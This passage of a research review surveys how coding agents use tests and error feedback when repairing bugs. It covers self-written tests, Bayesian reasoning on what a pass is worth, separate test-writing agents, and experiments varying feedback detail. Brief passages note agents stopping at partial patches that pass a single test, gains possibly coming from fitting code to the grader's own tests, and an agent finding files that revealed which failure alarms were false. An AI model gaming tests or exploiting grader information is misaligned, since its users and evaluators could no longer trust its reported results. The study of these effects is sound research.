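The closest experiments on harder tasks still involve running some code. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called DeskCheck on 731 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench that covers four programming languages and often requires changes to several files. DeskCheck is named after the old practice of tracing a program by hand. To find a bug, the agent chooses an input, works out step by step what the code would do with it, and notes where the result differs from what the issue asks for. It runs no tests at this stage.

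One of the paper's examples is a bug in the web browser qutebrowser, which crashed on badly formed settings. The bug report mentioned a crash while the program looped over the settings. Claude Code, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote tests for seven of the eight affected functions but overlooked the eighth, which has no such loop but crashes on the same settings. DeskCheck found the eighth function by following the calls from one function to the next. In another task, mini-SWE-agent spent 14 steps trying to build a test that needed several processes at once, then gave up and submitted a patch with the wrong condition. DeskCheck first wrote the same patch but caught the error by reasoning through the patch.

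Liu and colleagues also measured how much of the developers' fix each agent located on 107 Python tasks. Ordinary agents, which ran tests to find the bug, edited 81 to 90% of the correct files on average. But mini-SWE-agent edited only 46% of the correct functions, compared with about 65% for DeskCheck using the same models. Claude Code came much closer, at 58% against DeskCheck's 60%. So the file counts in Lin and colleagues' trial may include many cases in which an agent opened the right file but missed part of the problem. Running tests might not have filled that gap, since the ordinary agents in Liu and colleagues' study could run tests and still missed functions.

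DeskCheck does run tests once it has a patch, and revises the patch if they fail. It resolved 59.4% of the tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna, against 53.1% for mini-SWE-agent, and the gains were larger with the other two models. The researchers also switched off the reasoning steps on a sample of 100 tasks. Without any of them, the score fell from 68% to 53%. The single step whose removal lowered the score most, to 61%, was working out inputs and expected outputs before writing the final tests. Without that step, the agent still wrote and ran tests, but they were less useful. Reading code seems to have helped these agents find bugs more than running it did, while good tests still helped them check the repair.

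These tasks also leave more room for improvement. When Tao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 feedback from reference tests, its resolution rate on SWE-bench Pro rose by 11.8 percentage points, so a newer model still makes many mistakes that a good test can expose.

Some tasks can't be done just by reading the code. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 124 questions about code bases, many of them about how a program behaves while it runs. One question asked why an email-forwarding service sometimes sent replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 in Codex started a database, created two contacts with the same reply address and sent four test replies. This let it observe one going to the wrong user, although it missed another case that the graders required. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code and met a third of the criteria.

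The models that answered best generally ran code more often. When Claude models failed a criterion, the most common reason (46% of cases) was that they had explained the code without evidence from running it. The graders had asked for this evidence, so agents that ran nothing were bound to lose marks. The agents also had to explain code, not repair it. Developers investigating a fault in a live service often need such evidence too, but the short bug fixes in Lin and colleagues' trial rarely required it.

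## Tests the agent writes for itself

In Lin and colleagues' trial, most of the failed repairs had passed at least one test that the agent chose to run. Agents write many of these tests themselves, so the same misreading of the request can end up in both the patch and the test. For example, an agent that has misunderstood the shop's rounding rule may write a test that expects 2 for ratings of 2 and 3, and the faulty patch will pass it. An agent that never thinks about halves may test only ratings like 4 and 4, whose average needs no rounding, so its test can't reveal the error either.

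### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a shared blind spot reduces the value of a pass. Let *p* be the probability that a patch is right before anyone tests it. Let *s* be the rate at which the test passes right patches, and *f* the rate at which it passes wrong ones. The probability that a patch is right, given that it passed, is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all patches that are right and pass. The denominator adds the share that are wrong and pass anyway.

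Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.95, so that 57% of all patches are right and pass. If *f* is 0.2, another 8% are wrong and pass, and the probability that a passing patch is right is 0.57/0.65, or 0.88. If *f* is 0.8, 32% are wrong and pass, and the probability is only 0.64. The agent has then learned almost nothing from the pass, since the probability was 0.6 before the test. When *f* equals *s*, the probability stays at 0.6 after a pass.

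A shared blind spot raises *f*, because the wrong patches that matter are the ones this agent writes. A test might catch most wrong patches by other programmers but miss nearly all of those by the agent that wrote it. Writing more tests helps only if their errors are independent. Three independent tests, each with an *f* of 0.2, would all pass a wrong patch less than 1% of the time. But if the agent has misread the request, all three may contain the same misreading, in which case the second and third add nothing.

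Some measured results fall in the same range as the invented ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of how researchers judge patches, cites two sets of patches that had passed tests written by a model. The hidden evaluation failed 50 of 229 patches in the first set and 58 of 176 in the second. So a patch that passed the model's tests was correct 78% of the time in the first set and 67% in the second.

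### Tests written after the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much a model's own faulty code affects the tests it writes next. They collected wrong solutions that five models had written to short Python problems, excluded those that failed more than half of the reference tests, and kept the one for each problem whose fault was hardest to expose. The models then wrote tests either in a session that already contained the request for code and the faulty program, or in a new session with only the task description.

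Tests from the fresh sessions detected about 25% of the faults, and tests written after the code detected about 14%. All five models did worse after seeing the code. A test counted as detecting a fault only if the faulty program failed it and the correct program passed it. Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose difficult faults, so the difference between them matters more than either rate.

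A model that saw both the task description and the code wrote barely better tests than one that saw only the code. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or for a review of the finished tests, did not make the tests as good as those written from the description alone. With the review step, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests as it did from the description alone, but they detected fewer faults.

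Coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, was similar in most conditions, so it doesn't explain the gap either. The tests from fresh sessions often triggered the faulty behaviour less than the others did, yet they detected it more. This suggests that many tests written after the code use an input that triggers the fault but expect the wrong answer, like the test that expects 2 for ratings of 2 and 3. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When models wrote tests from buggy code, only about 3% of the tests failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. Models that reason before answering tended to write more tests that accepted the bug.

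In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) trained a small model to misread "at most n" as "fewer than n". The model then wrote small tasks and programs to solve them, and the researchers ran the programs to get the answers. On all 431 tasks of this kind that they could check in the first round, the answer followed the misreading. After more training on such answers, the model read the phrase correctly in no more than 3% of samples. When the answers came from programs written by the original model, which did not misread the phrase, the rate rose to 23–58%.

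As Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge, the first result is close to inevitable, because running a program shows what it does, not what it should do. The second result depended on having a model known to be free of the error, and a developer usually can't be sure of that with a second agent.

Other tests have nothing to do with the bug. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) give the example of an agent repairing a date-formatting function that mishandles regional formats. The agent writes a test that checks whether the output is a string. The test passes, but it would have passed before the repair too. To find out how common such tests are, Xu and Wu recorded 3,730 checks that GPT-5.6-sol ran while working on 110 repair tasks. They replayed each check on the original buggy code, on the agent's code as it was when the check first ran, and on the developers' fix.

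Of the passing checks that could be compared, 46% also passed on the buggy code. In 23.8% of the runs without any intervention, these were the only passing checks the agent had collected when it submitted a patch. Such checks can show that the patch hasn't broken anything, but they are not evidence that it has fixed the bug.

Xu and Wu then tried telling the agent when a check it had passed would also have passed on the buggy code. This reduced the share of runs that ended on such uninformative checks by 7.8 percentage points compared with a general reminder to reconsider its evidence. The number of bugs fixed did not detectably change.

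### More tests or fewer

If an agent's own tests often miss its mistakes, writing more of them should make little difference. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. In 3,000 of these runs, six models each attempted all 500 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, with a prompt that advised them to test edge cases but left other decisions about testing to them.

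| Model | Tasks on which it wrote test files (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4 | 71.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6 | 63.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4 | 60.0 |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and solved nearly as many tasks as the best model, while Kimi K2 Thinking almost always wrote one and solved fewer. This comparison can't show whether tests help, because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing each model's solved and unsolved tasks avoids that problem, and the rates of test writing differ only slightly between them. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote test files on 84.9% of the tasks it solved and 79.7% of those it didn't. Agents that wrote tests ran them more often on the tasks they failed, probably because harder tasks take more attempts.

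The other 2,000 runs come closer to an experiment. Chen and colleagues asked two models that wrote tests less often to create at least one new test file per task, and told two frequent test writers not to create any. The models often complied. On 93.2% of tasks, GPT-5.2 wrote a test file where it had written none before. It solved 359 tasks with each prompt, although 27 tasks changed from failure to success and 27 changed the other way. Gemini 3 Pro, also told to write tests, solved five fewer tasks than before. Of the two models told not to write them, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved nine fewer.

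None of these differences is statistically significant, though both models that stopped writing tests did slightly worse. Together, they gained 91 tasks and lost 113, a gap that chance could easily produce. For Kimi K2 Thinking alone, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so a meaningful loss is still possible. The savings in input tokens were much clearer. Without new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner used 33% fewer.

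The study counts only new test files with recognisable names, so an agent that only ran the project's existing tests or typed a quick check at the command line counts as having written no test. The result is therefore about writing test files and does not show that checking is useless. Another limitation is that each model attempted each task only once per prompt, and some of the original runs used an earlier release of the harness.

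The contents of the files may explain part of the result. Tests usually contain assertions, which are statements that fail unless some condition holds, but these files contained more statements that only print a value. On the tasks it solved with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 print statements and five assertions. The other models whose files the researchers analysed also wrote more print statements than assertions.

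A printed value doesn't pass or fail, so the model has to check whether it is right. Printing can help when the model is still working out what the code does, because an unexpected value can correct a misreading. But an agent that takes 2 to be the correct average of the ratings 2 and 3 will accept a printed 2 and continue. If it writes an assertion instead, it has to supply the expected value itself, and more than half of the assertions in these files required an exact match.

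### Right code that fails a wrong test

A test can also wrongly fail a correct patch, which is a low *s* in the formula. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) describes an example from HumanEval. GPT-4o wrote a correct function, then wrote a test that expected 1 where the specification required 4. When the function failed the test, the model changed it into an incorrect one. When the model instead traced what the function did with the same input, without an expected answer to match, it kept the correct version.

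Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error on a larger scale in *SWEPatchTest*. They collected 82,579 patches from many agents for 619 repair tasks and used each task's official tests to sort the patches into right and wrong. They then had coding agents write tests for each task and ran every patch against them. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the right ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of the wrong patches and accepting 76.5% of the right ones.

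With GPT-5.6-sol's figures and a *p* of 0.6, a pass would raise the probability that a patch is right to about 0.87. The agent would learn much less from a failure. About 46% of the patches that didn't pass would be right, so an agent that revised after every failure would make nearly half of its revisions to code that was already right. These figures are averages over tasks chosen partly because they were difficult to test, so they should be better for bugs that are easier to test. But the agents that wrote the tests had not written the patches, and an agent's tests of its own patches would probably let more wrong ones through.

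One task shows that both errors can occur in a single test. The web server Caddy failed to start when its configuration gave several default addresses. GPT-5.6-sol wrote a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix, which is the usual standard for a good test. But the test also required an error when the list of addresses was empty, which the issue had not asked for, so it rejected a patch that passed the official tests. It also didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do check, so it passed a patch that they reject. The issue doesn't mention the order, so the official tests also require something it didn't ask for.

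Some researchers try to filter out bad tests before an agent acts on them. In *ExeCRE*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model write several simple, slow programs for the same problem and run them all on many random inputs. A statistical method estimates from the pattern of agreement which program is most reliable, and that program's outputs become the expected answers. With GPT-5.2 on 182 competition-style problems, ExeCRE gave misleading feedback on correct code in an average of 14.0 cases, compared with 113.2 for an earlier method. The method should work well when the programs make different mistakes. If they all round halves the wrong way, they will agree and the method won't detect the mistake.

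### A separate agent as test writer

*SWE-Doctor* (2026) tried having a separate tool, rather than the repairing agent, write the test that reproduces the bug. It replaced that step in mini-SWE-agent with each of three tools built for the purpose, and all three versions resolved fewer issues than the original agent. One tool, AssertFlip, produced valid tests for 70% of the issues, meaning tests that failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix. The agent resolved only two more of those issues than before, because it could stop at a partial patch that passed the single test. Where the tests were invalid, all three versions did worse than the original.

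Tao and colleagues' ExecCritic, which has a test agent and a repair agent, uses strict rules meant to avoid some of these problems. The repair agent first writes a patch on its own. The harness then runs the frozen test on the patch and returns the output, but not the test's source code. The harness submits a passing patch at once, and the repair agent can revise a failing one up to five times.

Their example of the empty-list problem comes from Django. A function should raise an error if its `real_apps` argument has the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only if `real_apps` counted as true. Python treats an empty list as false, so an empty list skipped the check. The test agent, which had not seen this patch, had written a test that calls the function with an empty list and checks that it raises the error. The patch failed this test. The repair agent then changed the condition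 to `if real_apps is not None`, which an empty list satisfies, and the new patch passed.

Whether this arrangement helps on average depends on who writes the test. Tao and colleagues used the same repair agent throughout, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and changed only the source of the tests. The table shows the agent's results on SWE-bench Verified and those of a version trained to use feedback.

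| Source of the test | Valid tests (%) | Resolved, original repair agent (%) | Resolved, trained repair agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen, untrained | 22.2 | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| Qwen, trained to write tests | 62.2 | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8 | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| Reference tests | – | 69.4 | 77.6 |

The original repair agent solved about 20 fewer of the 500 tasks (3.9 percentage points) with the untrained Qwen model's tests, and about 20 more with GPT-5.6-sol's. The harness accepts any test that fails on the buggy code, and a test that checks for the wrong behaviour can fail there as easily as a good one. The agent's first patch was already correct 61% of the time, so there were many correct patches that a bad test could lead it to break. A better repair agent therefore needs a better test writer, because more of its first patches are correct and could be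 broken in response to a false alarm.

The same procedure helped GPT-5.6, which wrote both the tests and the repairs in separate sessions. Its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 81.5% to 85.7%, a gain of 4.2 points, or about half the 8.2 points gained with reference tests. On SWE-bench Pro, its own tests added only 0.7 points, compared with 11.8 for reference tests. Tao and colleagues suggest that one test covers too little of a larger task. The typical task has three fail-to-pass tests in SWE-bench Pro and one in SWE-bench Verified, and the averages are 14.4 and 3.0. A test agent that focuses on one behaviour may write a valid test but leave the others unchecked.

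### Training a better test writer

Tao and colleagues trained the Qwen test agent in two stages. In the first, it learned from 5,000 examples in which a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, explored a project and wrote a test. This raised the share of its tests that were valid from 22.2% to 39.6%. Doubling the number of examples brought no further gain.

The second stage used reinforcement learning. The test agent wrote eight tests for each bug, and the training software ran each test on the buggy code, the developers' fix, and up to eight other patches already known to be right or wrong. A test received no reward if it passed on the buggy code or failed on the developers' fix. A valid test received a reward between 0.2 and 1.0, depending on how well it separated the right patches from the wrong ones. The measure of separation was the average of the share of right patches that passed and the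 share of wrong patches that failed, which is (*s* + 1 − *f*)/2 in the notation used earlier. A test that every patch passes or every patch fails scores only 0.5 on this measure, so the agent could not get the full reward just by writing lenient or strict tests.

This stage raised the share of valid tests to 62.2%. With tests from the trained agent, the original repair agent resolved 64.1% of tasks, 1.2 points below its result with GPT-5.6-sol's tests. A fairly small model can therefore learn to write useful tests, at least for Python projects like the ones it trained on. In other languages, the share of valid tests varied widely. It was 66.7% for Rust, 58.3% for C++, 26.1% for C and 2.4% for Java.

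The reference tests are the benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests, which the grader runs again at the end. The repair agent therefore saw results from some of the tests used to grade it, and some of the gain may come from fitting the code to those tests. Even good independent tests would not have that advantage, so a developer can't expect a gain like the 11.8 points on SWE-bench Pro from tests that someone else writes from the same request.

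These experiments also do not show how much of the benefit comes from separating test writing from repair. Tao and colleagues varied the quality of the separate test writer but did not compare it with the same model writing an equally strict test during its own repair. With the untrained Qwen model, results were worse with separation. Konstantinou and colleagues provide better evidence for separation, since they found that the same model detected more faults when it could not see its own code. Separation seems to improve a given model's tests, but a weak model's tests may still be too poor to use.

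### Noisy tests and vague requests in theory

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) study what an agent can gain from tests that may be wrong. They consider two rules for choosing among several finished programs. The strict rule requires a program to pass every test in a suite, while the softer rule uses the average share of tests passed. If a single test in a suite expects the wrong answer, every correct program fails the strict rule but can still score well on the softer one.

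They prove a version of this for comparing how two programs behave. With *m* test suites, the average share of matching results has a signal-to-noise ratio at least *m*² times that of a rule requiring every result to match. In one experiment on quantum-programming problems, the model GPT-OSS-120B wrote ten programs and ten test suites for each problem. A program picked at random was right 42.0% of the time. Picking the program that fully passed the largest number of suites raised this to 48.5%, and picking the one with the highest average pass rate raised it to 54.1%. So even unreliable tests are useful, as long as one failure doesn't settle the outcome. In ExecCritic, by contrast, a single test determines whether the repair agent can stop.

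The other part concerns an agent that revises its program after each round of feedback. Menet and colleagues divide the quality of a program into two components. The agent can observe one of them by running code, for example whether the syntax is valid, how a library function behaves, and whether the program passes the agent's own tests. The other is whether the program and its tests match what the user wanted, and the agent can learn about this only from the request. They then add up how far the agent falls short of the best possible program over *T* rounds, a quantity known as regret. Its expected value is at most

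*β*√(*T*Γ) + *T*Δ

In the first term, Γ measures the agent's uncertainty about what it can observe, and *β* depends on how many different programs it could write. If Γ levels off as the agent learns, this term grows only with the square root of *T*, so the average shortfall it adds per round shrinks towards zero. The second term adds Δ every round, so it grows in proportion to *T*. Δ is the loss that remains when the agent knows everything it could learn by running code but the request is still ambiguous.

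Suppose the shop had asked for a whole number without saying how to round halves. The agent can run `round` and learn that Python turns 2.5 into 2, but it can't learn from running more code whether the shop wanted 2 or 3.

The result holds for an idealised agent that picks each program with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the evidence so far. It is also an upper limit on the shortfall, so it doesn't prove that a real agent must lose this much. Menet and colleagues therefore estimated Δ from experiments, as the gap between a model's final success rate with reference tests and its rate with tests it wrote itself. For Qwen3-235B after ten rounds, the gap was 30.7 percentage points on difficult Python tasks, 16.1 on the quantum-programming problems, and about zero on LeetCode puzzles. The LeetCode descriptions usually include sample inputs and outputs, which remove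 much of the ambiguity.

When the researchers added similar examples to the quantum-programming tasks, the gain from feedback rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points. But a model had written those examples from the reference tests, so they also revealed part of what the grader would check.

On SWE-bench Verified, the gap for MiniMax M2.7 was 5.26 points, which suggests that most of these issues describe the required behaviour fairly well. In the ExecCritic experiments on the same benchmark, the gap between GPT-5.6's own tests and reference tests was similar, at 4.0 points. On SWE-bench Pro, the corresponding gap was 11.1 points.

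Part of these gaps must come from poor test writing rather than vague requests. On the smaller programming tasks, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 improved greatly with reference tests but hardly at all with their own, although they had the same descriptions as Qwen3-235B. Training can improve test writing, so only the part caused by vague requests needs more information from the user.

Menet and colleagues suggest a way to detect that part without reference tests. The agent compares the programs from its last few rounds and asks the user to clarify the request if the programs behave differently. In their experiments, this method estimated Δ at 27.1 points on the difficult Python tasks and 11.7 on the quantum-programming ones, somewhat below the figures from reference tests. Programs that all misread the request in the same way behave alike, which would lead the method to underestimate Δ.

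## How much the error message has to say

Even a correct test may give the agent little information about the bug. When the shop's averaging function fails, the agent might learn only that something is wrong. It might also learn which test failed, or that the function returned 2 where the test expected 3. A person could also explain how Python's rounding rule produced the 2. Researchers have measured how often agents repair their code after each kind of message.

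### Explanations from people and from models

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' ability to diagnose faults limits how well they repair code. For each of 40 GPT-4 programs that had failed their tests, GPT-4 wrote two explanations of what was wrong, and people wrote two more. Sixteen people took part. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs from each explanation. With its own explanations, 33.3% of the repairs passed every test, compared with 52.6% with the human ones. On the hardest problems, 3.7% passed with GPT-4's explanations and 14.7% with the human ones.

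Only two of the participants' 80 explanations contained more than one line of code, so the participants were not simply supplying the answer. Seven of their explanations were obviously inaccurate, compared with 32 of GPT-4's 80. Some participants also said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. In a separate experiment, weaker models repaired more programs when a stronger model wrote the explanations.

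This was a small study of a model that is now old, but a later comparison also found that explanations vary in value. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, 2025) reports that models repaired 53.1% of faulty programs after a minimal message, 57.9% after seeing test results, and 62.9% after the better of two kinds of model-written explanation. They repaired only 48.8% after the other kind, fewer than after the minimal message.

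### A bare verdict or the name of the test

Cuadron and Gupta tested how little outside feedback an agent needs. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, gives an agent 20 requests in a row on the same Python project and runs hidden tests after each one. When the agent unknowingly submitted code that failed these tests, they told it to fix the code and submit again, in a message beginning "External verification of your previous submission failed". One variant added the names of the failing tests, but not their contents. Another repeated the basic message after every failed repair.

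Cuadron and Gupta gave the agent the message either in the conversation in which it had written the code or in a new one containing only the latest request, the message and the code. The table shows the percentage of misses repaired in the experiments for which they report a result for the bare message.

| Model | Conversation | Bare message, one round | Tests named, one round | Bare message, repeated |
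|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Same | 45.4 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | Same | 44.6 | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Same | 37.4 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 | Same | 30.0 | 46.4 | 53.9 (eight rounds) |
| Kimi K3 | Same | 29.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 (eight rounds) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | New | 16.8 | 44.5 | 28.8 (four rounds) |
| GPT-6.1-sol | New | 12.6 | 37.1 | 14.4 (four rounds) |

In the same conversation, a message with almost no content led agents to repair 29 to 45% of the misses. Those agents could fix the code but had no reason to look at it again. For the two models tested with both kinds of message, naming the tests added 16 or 17 percentage points, about as much as two further rounds of the bare message. A test's name can reveal much of what it checks. If the shop's failing test were called `test_half_rounds_up`, the agent would hardly need to see the test itself.

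In a new conversation, the bare message worked much less well, and naming the tests made a larger difference. Cuadron and Gupta point out that the agent has to rediscover its own work before it can fix it. The failures also differed, because some were left over from earlier requests. The agent received only the latest request's description, so with a bare message it could look in the wrong place. Even with the test names, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired fewer misses than in the original conversation, 28.2% and 32.5% respectively.

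The names came from the same hidden tests that graded the repair, so they gave the agent a hint about those tests as well as about the fault. *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) recommends that researchers report exactly what feedback an agent received and whether it came from public or hidden tests, because giving an agent a full list of failures can produce very different results from giving it only a final verdict.

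### Why further rounds bring less

When Cuadron and Gupta kept repeating the bare message in the same conversation, GPT-5.6's repair rate rose from 30.0% after one round to 38.1% after two and 47.6% after four. The next four rounds added only 6.3 points. If every miss had stood a 30% chance of repair in each round, eight rounds would have fixed 94% of them.

Part of the reason is that early rounds remove the easier misses. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) suggests that this also explains why GPT-4 gained almost nothing by its third repair attempt, while a small Qwen model was still improving at its fifth. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) cites an older system in which the last 15 of 20 attempts added 2.4%. Late attempts also use many model calls. In BOBA-Bench, GPT-5.6 needed a median of 16.5 model calls to repair a miss, and used 78 on the misses it never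 repaired.

An agent also learns very little from a repeated verdict. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, show this with information theory. Suppose the right change is one of *N* equally likely candidates. Identifying it takes log₂ *N* bits of information, or about 10 bits if *N* is 1,000. A verdict of right or wrong provides at most one bit, and only if both outcomes are equally likely. An agent that tries one of the 1,000 candidates and learns that it is wrong gains about 0.0014 bits (log₂ 1,000 − log₂ 999). Real models do much better because they start with a good idea of which changes are plausible. Once they have tried those, another bare rejection gives them little help in choosing what to try next.

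More detailed feedback can contain more information about the fault. If *L* is the faulty line, *b* the verdict, *y* the value the program returned and *τ* a trace (a record of the program's values at each step), then

*I*(*L*; *b*) ≤ *I*(*L*; *y*) ≤ *I*(*L*; *τ*)

where *I* is the number of bits that each kind of feedback provides about *L*. The trace determines the returned value, and the returned value determines the verdict, so information can be lost at each stage but not added.

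This helps explain which failures are hardest to repair. When a program crashes, as the shop's function does on an empty list, the error usually points near the fault, but when a program returns the wrong answer, the error points to the test's assertion, wherever the fault is. Adnan and Kuhn let four Qwen2.5 models revise short Python programs up to five times. Wrong answers made up 79% of the remaining failures on one set of tasks, 93% on another and all 40 on a third.

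They then returned to 1,014 of these failures from BigCodeBench, a set of short Python tasks, and gave the models a trace of one failing test. With the trace, the models resubmitted identical code in 8% of their repair attempts, down from 28%, and solved 299 of the tasks. When they instead wrote six new programs from scratch for each task, with no feedback, they solved 227. Many of the failures that seemed to need better feedback were therefore unlucky first attempts that the models could fix by starting again. On competition problems, where the models had often misunderstood the task, starting again solved 29 of 449 and using a trace solved 22, a difference that could be due to chance.

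Olausson and colleagues found in 2023 that writing more new programs worked better than repairing a few many times. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each once, it did about 5% better than with the same number of independent attempts. When it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each, it did 3% worse. Both experiments used short, self-contained programs, and starting again takes more work when an agent has already made changes throughout a large project.

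### What a fuller message should contain

Extra detail doesn't always help. The models solved 299 of the BigCodeBench tasks when Adnan and Kuhn supplied a trace for one failing test, but 261 when they supplied traces for every failing test. Long traces may distract a model from the relevant part.

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested the parts of an error message separately to see which ones mattered, using simple text adventure games rather than code. A small model submitted a plan of up to four commands, and a program checked it and returned an error if a command was not allowed. In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. The basic error gave only the position of the bad command. A fuller version also quoted the command and listed up to 12 commands the game would accept at that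 point, which here included taking the spork from the chest.

With the basic error and up to four attempts, a Qwen model won 14 of 50 games and a Llama model won eight. With the fuller message, they won 36 and 29. Almost all the gain came from the list of allowed commands. When the message gave the position and the rejected command but not the list, the models won 18 and nine games. Writing the fuller message in ordinary sentences made little difference, with 35 and 29 wins. When Ray and Goyal raised the limit from four attempts to eight in a subset of 15 games, the models won no more games with the basic error.

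A failing test can report the input, the expected value and the actual value, but it can rarely list the correct alternatives, so programmers shouldn't expect gains this large from better test output. A tool that enforces a known rule can also describe the fix, as the linters in Lopopolo's project did. Ray and Goyal also tried 15 short programming problems, but the models' first program passed the visible test every time, so they never received an error to act on. One of those programs failed the hidden tests.

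*RECODE-H* (Miao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about code. It gave models 102 tasks, each to implement a research paper's method in the paper's original code base, with up to ten rounds of feedback. The lowest level of feedback told the model that its code had failed and made the log available, and each higher level added to this. The table shows recall, the percentage of tasks solved within ten rounds.

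| Feedback after a failure | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of failure and the log | 29.4 | 10.8 | 14.7 |
| Plus a brief description of the error | 45.1 | 26.5 | 24.5 |
| Plus the cause | 55.9 | 43.1 | 33.3 |
| Plus how to correct it, in words | 63.7 | 49.0 | 33.3 |
| Plus the correct code | 71.6 | 70.6 | 48.0 |

GPT-5's rise from 29.4% to 71.6% overstates what a better error message can do, because the highest level of feedback includes the answer. Without the answer, GPT-5 reached 63.7%. Even the brief descriptions were written by a model that stood in for a human expert and could see the correct implementation, which an ordinary test runner does not have. The notice of failure and the log in the first row are closest to what a coding agent usually gets from its tools.

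Miao and colleagues attribute half of GPT-5's errors to missing knowledge or context and another third to misreading the paper or instructions. Only 11% were syntax errors, crashes or basic slips in the code. The log was probably not enough because running the program can show that its result is wrong but not what the paper meant, just as running `round` can't show which rule the shop wanted.

Models also differed in how well they used the feedback. GPT-5 acted on 80% of the feedback when it contained a brief description and 90% when it included the correct code. Claude Sonnet 4 acted on a smaller share as the feedback became more detailed, and telling it how to correct an error helped no more than telling it the cause.

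### Misleading messages and harmful repairs

A model may do worse with a test than with no test if the test misses the fault. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gave recent models 173 faulty programs for competition problems. On average, the models repaired 58.6% when they knew only that a program was wrong, 55.9% when they also received a test written by a model, and 51.8% when they had to write their own test first. Only a little over half of the tests exposed the fault.

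Even valid tests did not help much here. On the programs for which both kinds of test were valid, models repaired 63.9% with no test, 57.8% with the supplied test and 64.2% with their own. The models could read each of these short programs in full, along with a complete description of the problem, so a single test may add little or draw attention away from other cases. In BOBA-Bench, the agent had to search a whole project, which may be why the name of a failing test helped so much more.

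A repair can also break code that already worked. In BOBA-Bench's new-conversation experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 broke a previously passing test in 7.2% of rounds after the bare message and 12.0% after the message with test names, and GPT-6.1-sol did so in 4.9% and 12.6%. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the increase to larger changes. The agents also could not see the conversation in which they had written the code, so they could easily undo something they had done for a reason. On these figures, naming the tests was still worthwhile, because it repaired about 25 more misses in every 100 and broke a passing test in five to eight more rounds in every 100. But a user who checks only the repaired feature will overlook the new fault.

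Cuadron and Gupta also sent false alarms, telling agents that correct work had failed. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra received more than 4,400 of these in the same conversation. About 97% of the time, they changed the code and it still passed the hidden tests. They broke it less than 2% of the time and resubmitted it unchanged about 1% of the time. In an earlier run, GPT-5.6 resubmitted unchanged code after 11% of false alarms, but it had sometimes found files showing which alarms were false, evidence it lacked in the later run.

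These false alarms did far less harm than the bad tests in the ExecCritic experiments, where an untrained test writer lowered the number of bugs fixed. A bare false alarm doesn't specify any wrong behaviour for the agent to implement, and here the agent had only one round to respond. A test with the wrong expected value pushes the agent towards a specific mistake, and keeps doing so each round if the loop runs until the test passes.

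False alarms did more damage in a new conversation, where they led agents to break a passing test in 3.5 to 11.4% of cases, depending on the model and how often false alarms occurred. When Cuadron and Gupta kept agents in the same conversation and rejected half of all correct submissions, the agents spent about a third of their model calls on problems that did not exist.

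## What syntax checkers, linters and type checkers add

Tests need a working installation of the project and somebody who knows the right answers. Static checkers need much less because they only inspect the code, and most of them report the line at fault. But they help an agent only if they find mistakes that agents still make and the agent can act on a warning without breaking something else.

### Syntax checkers

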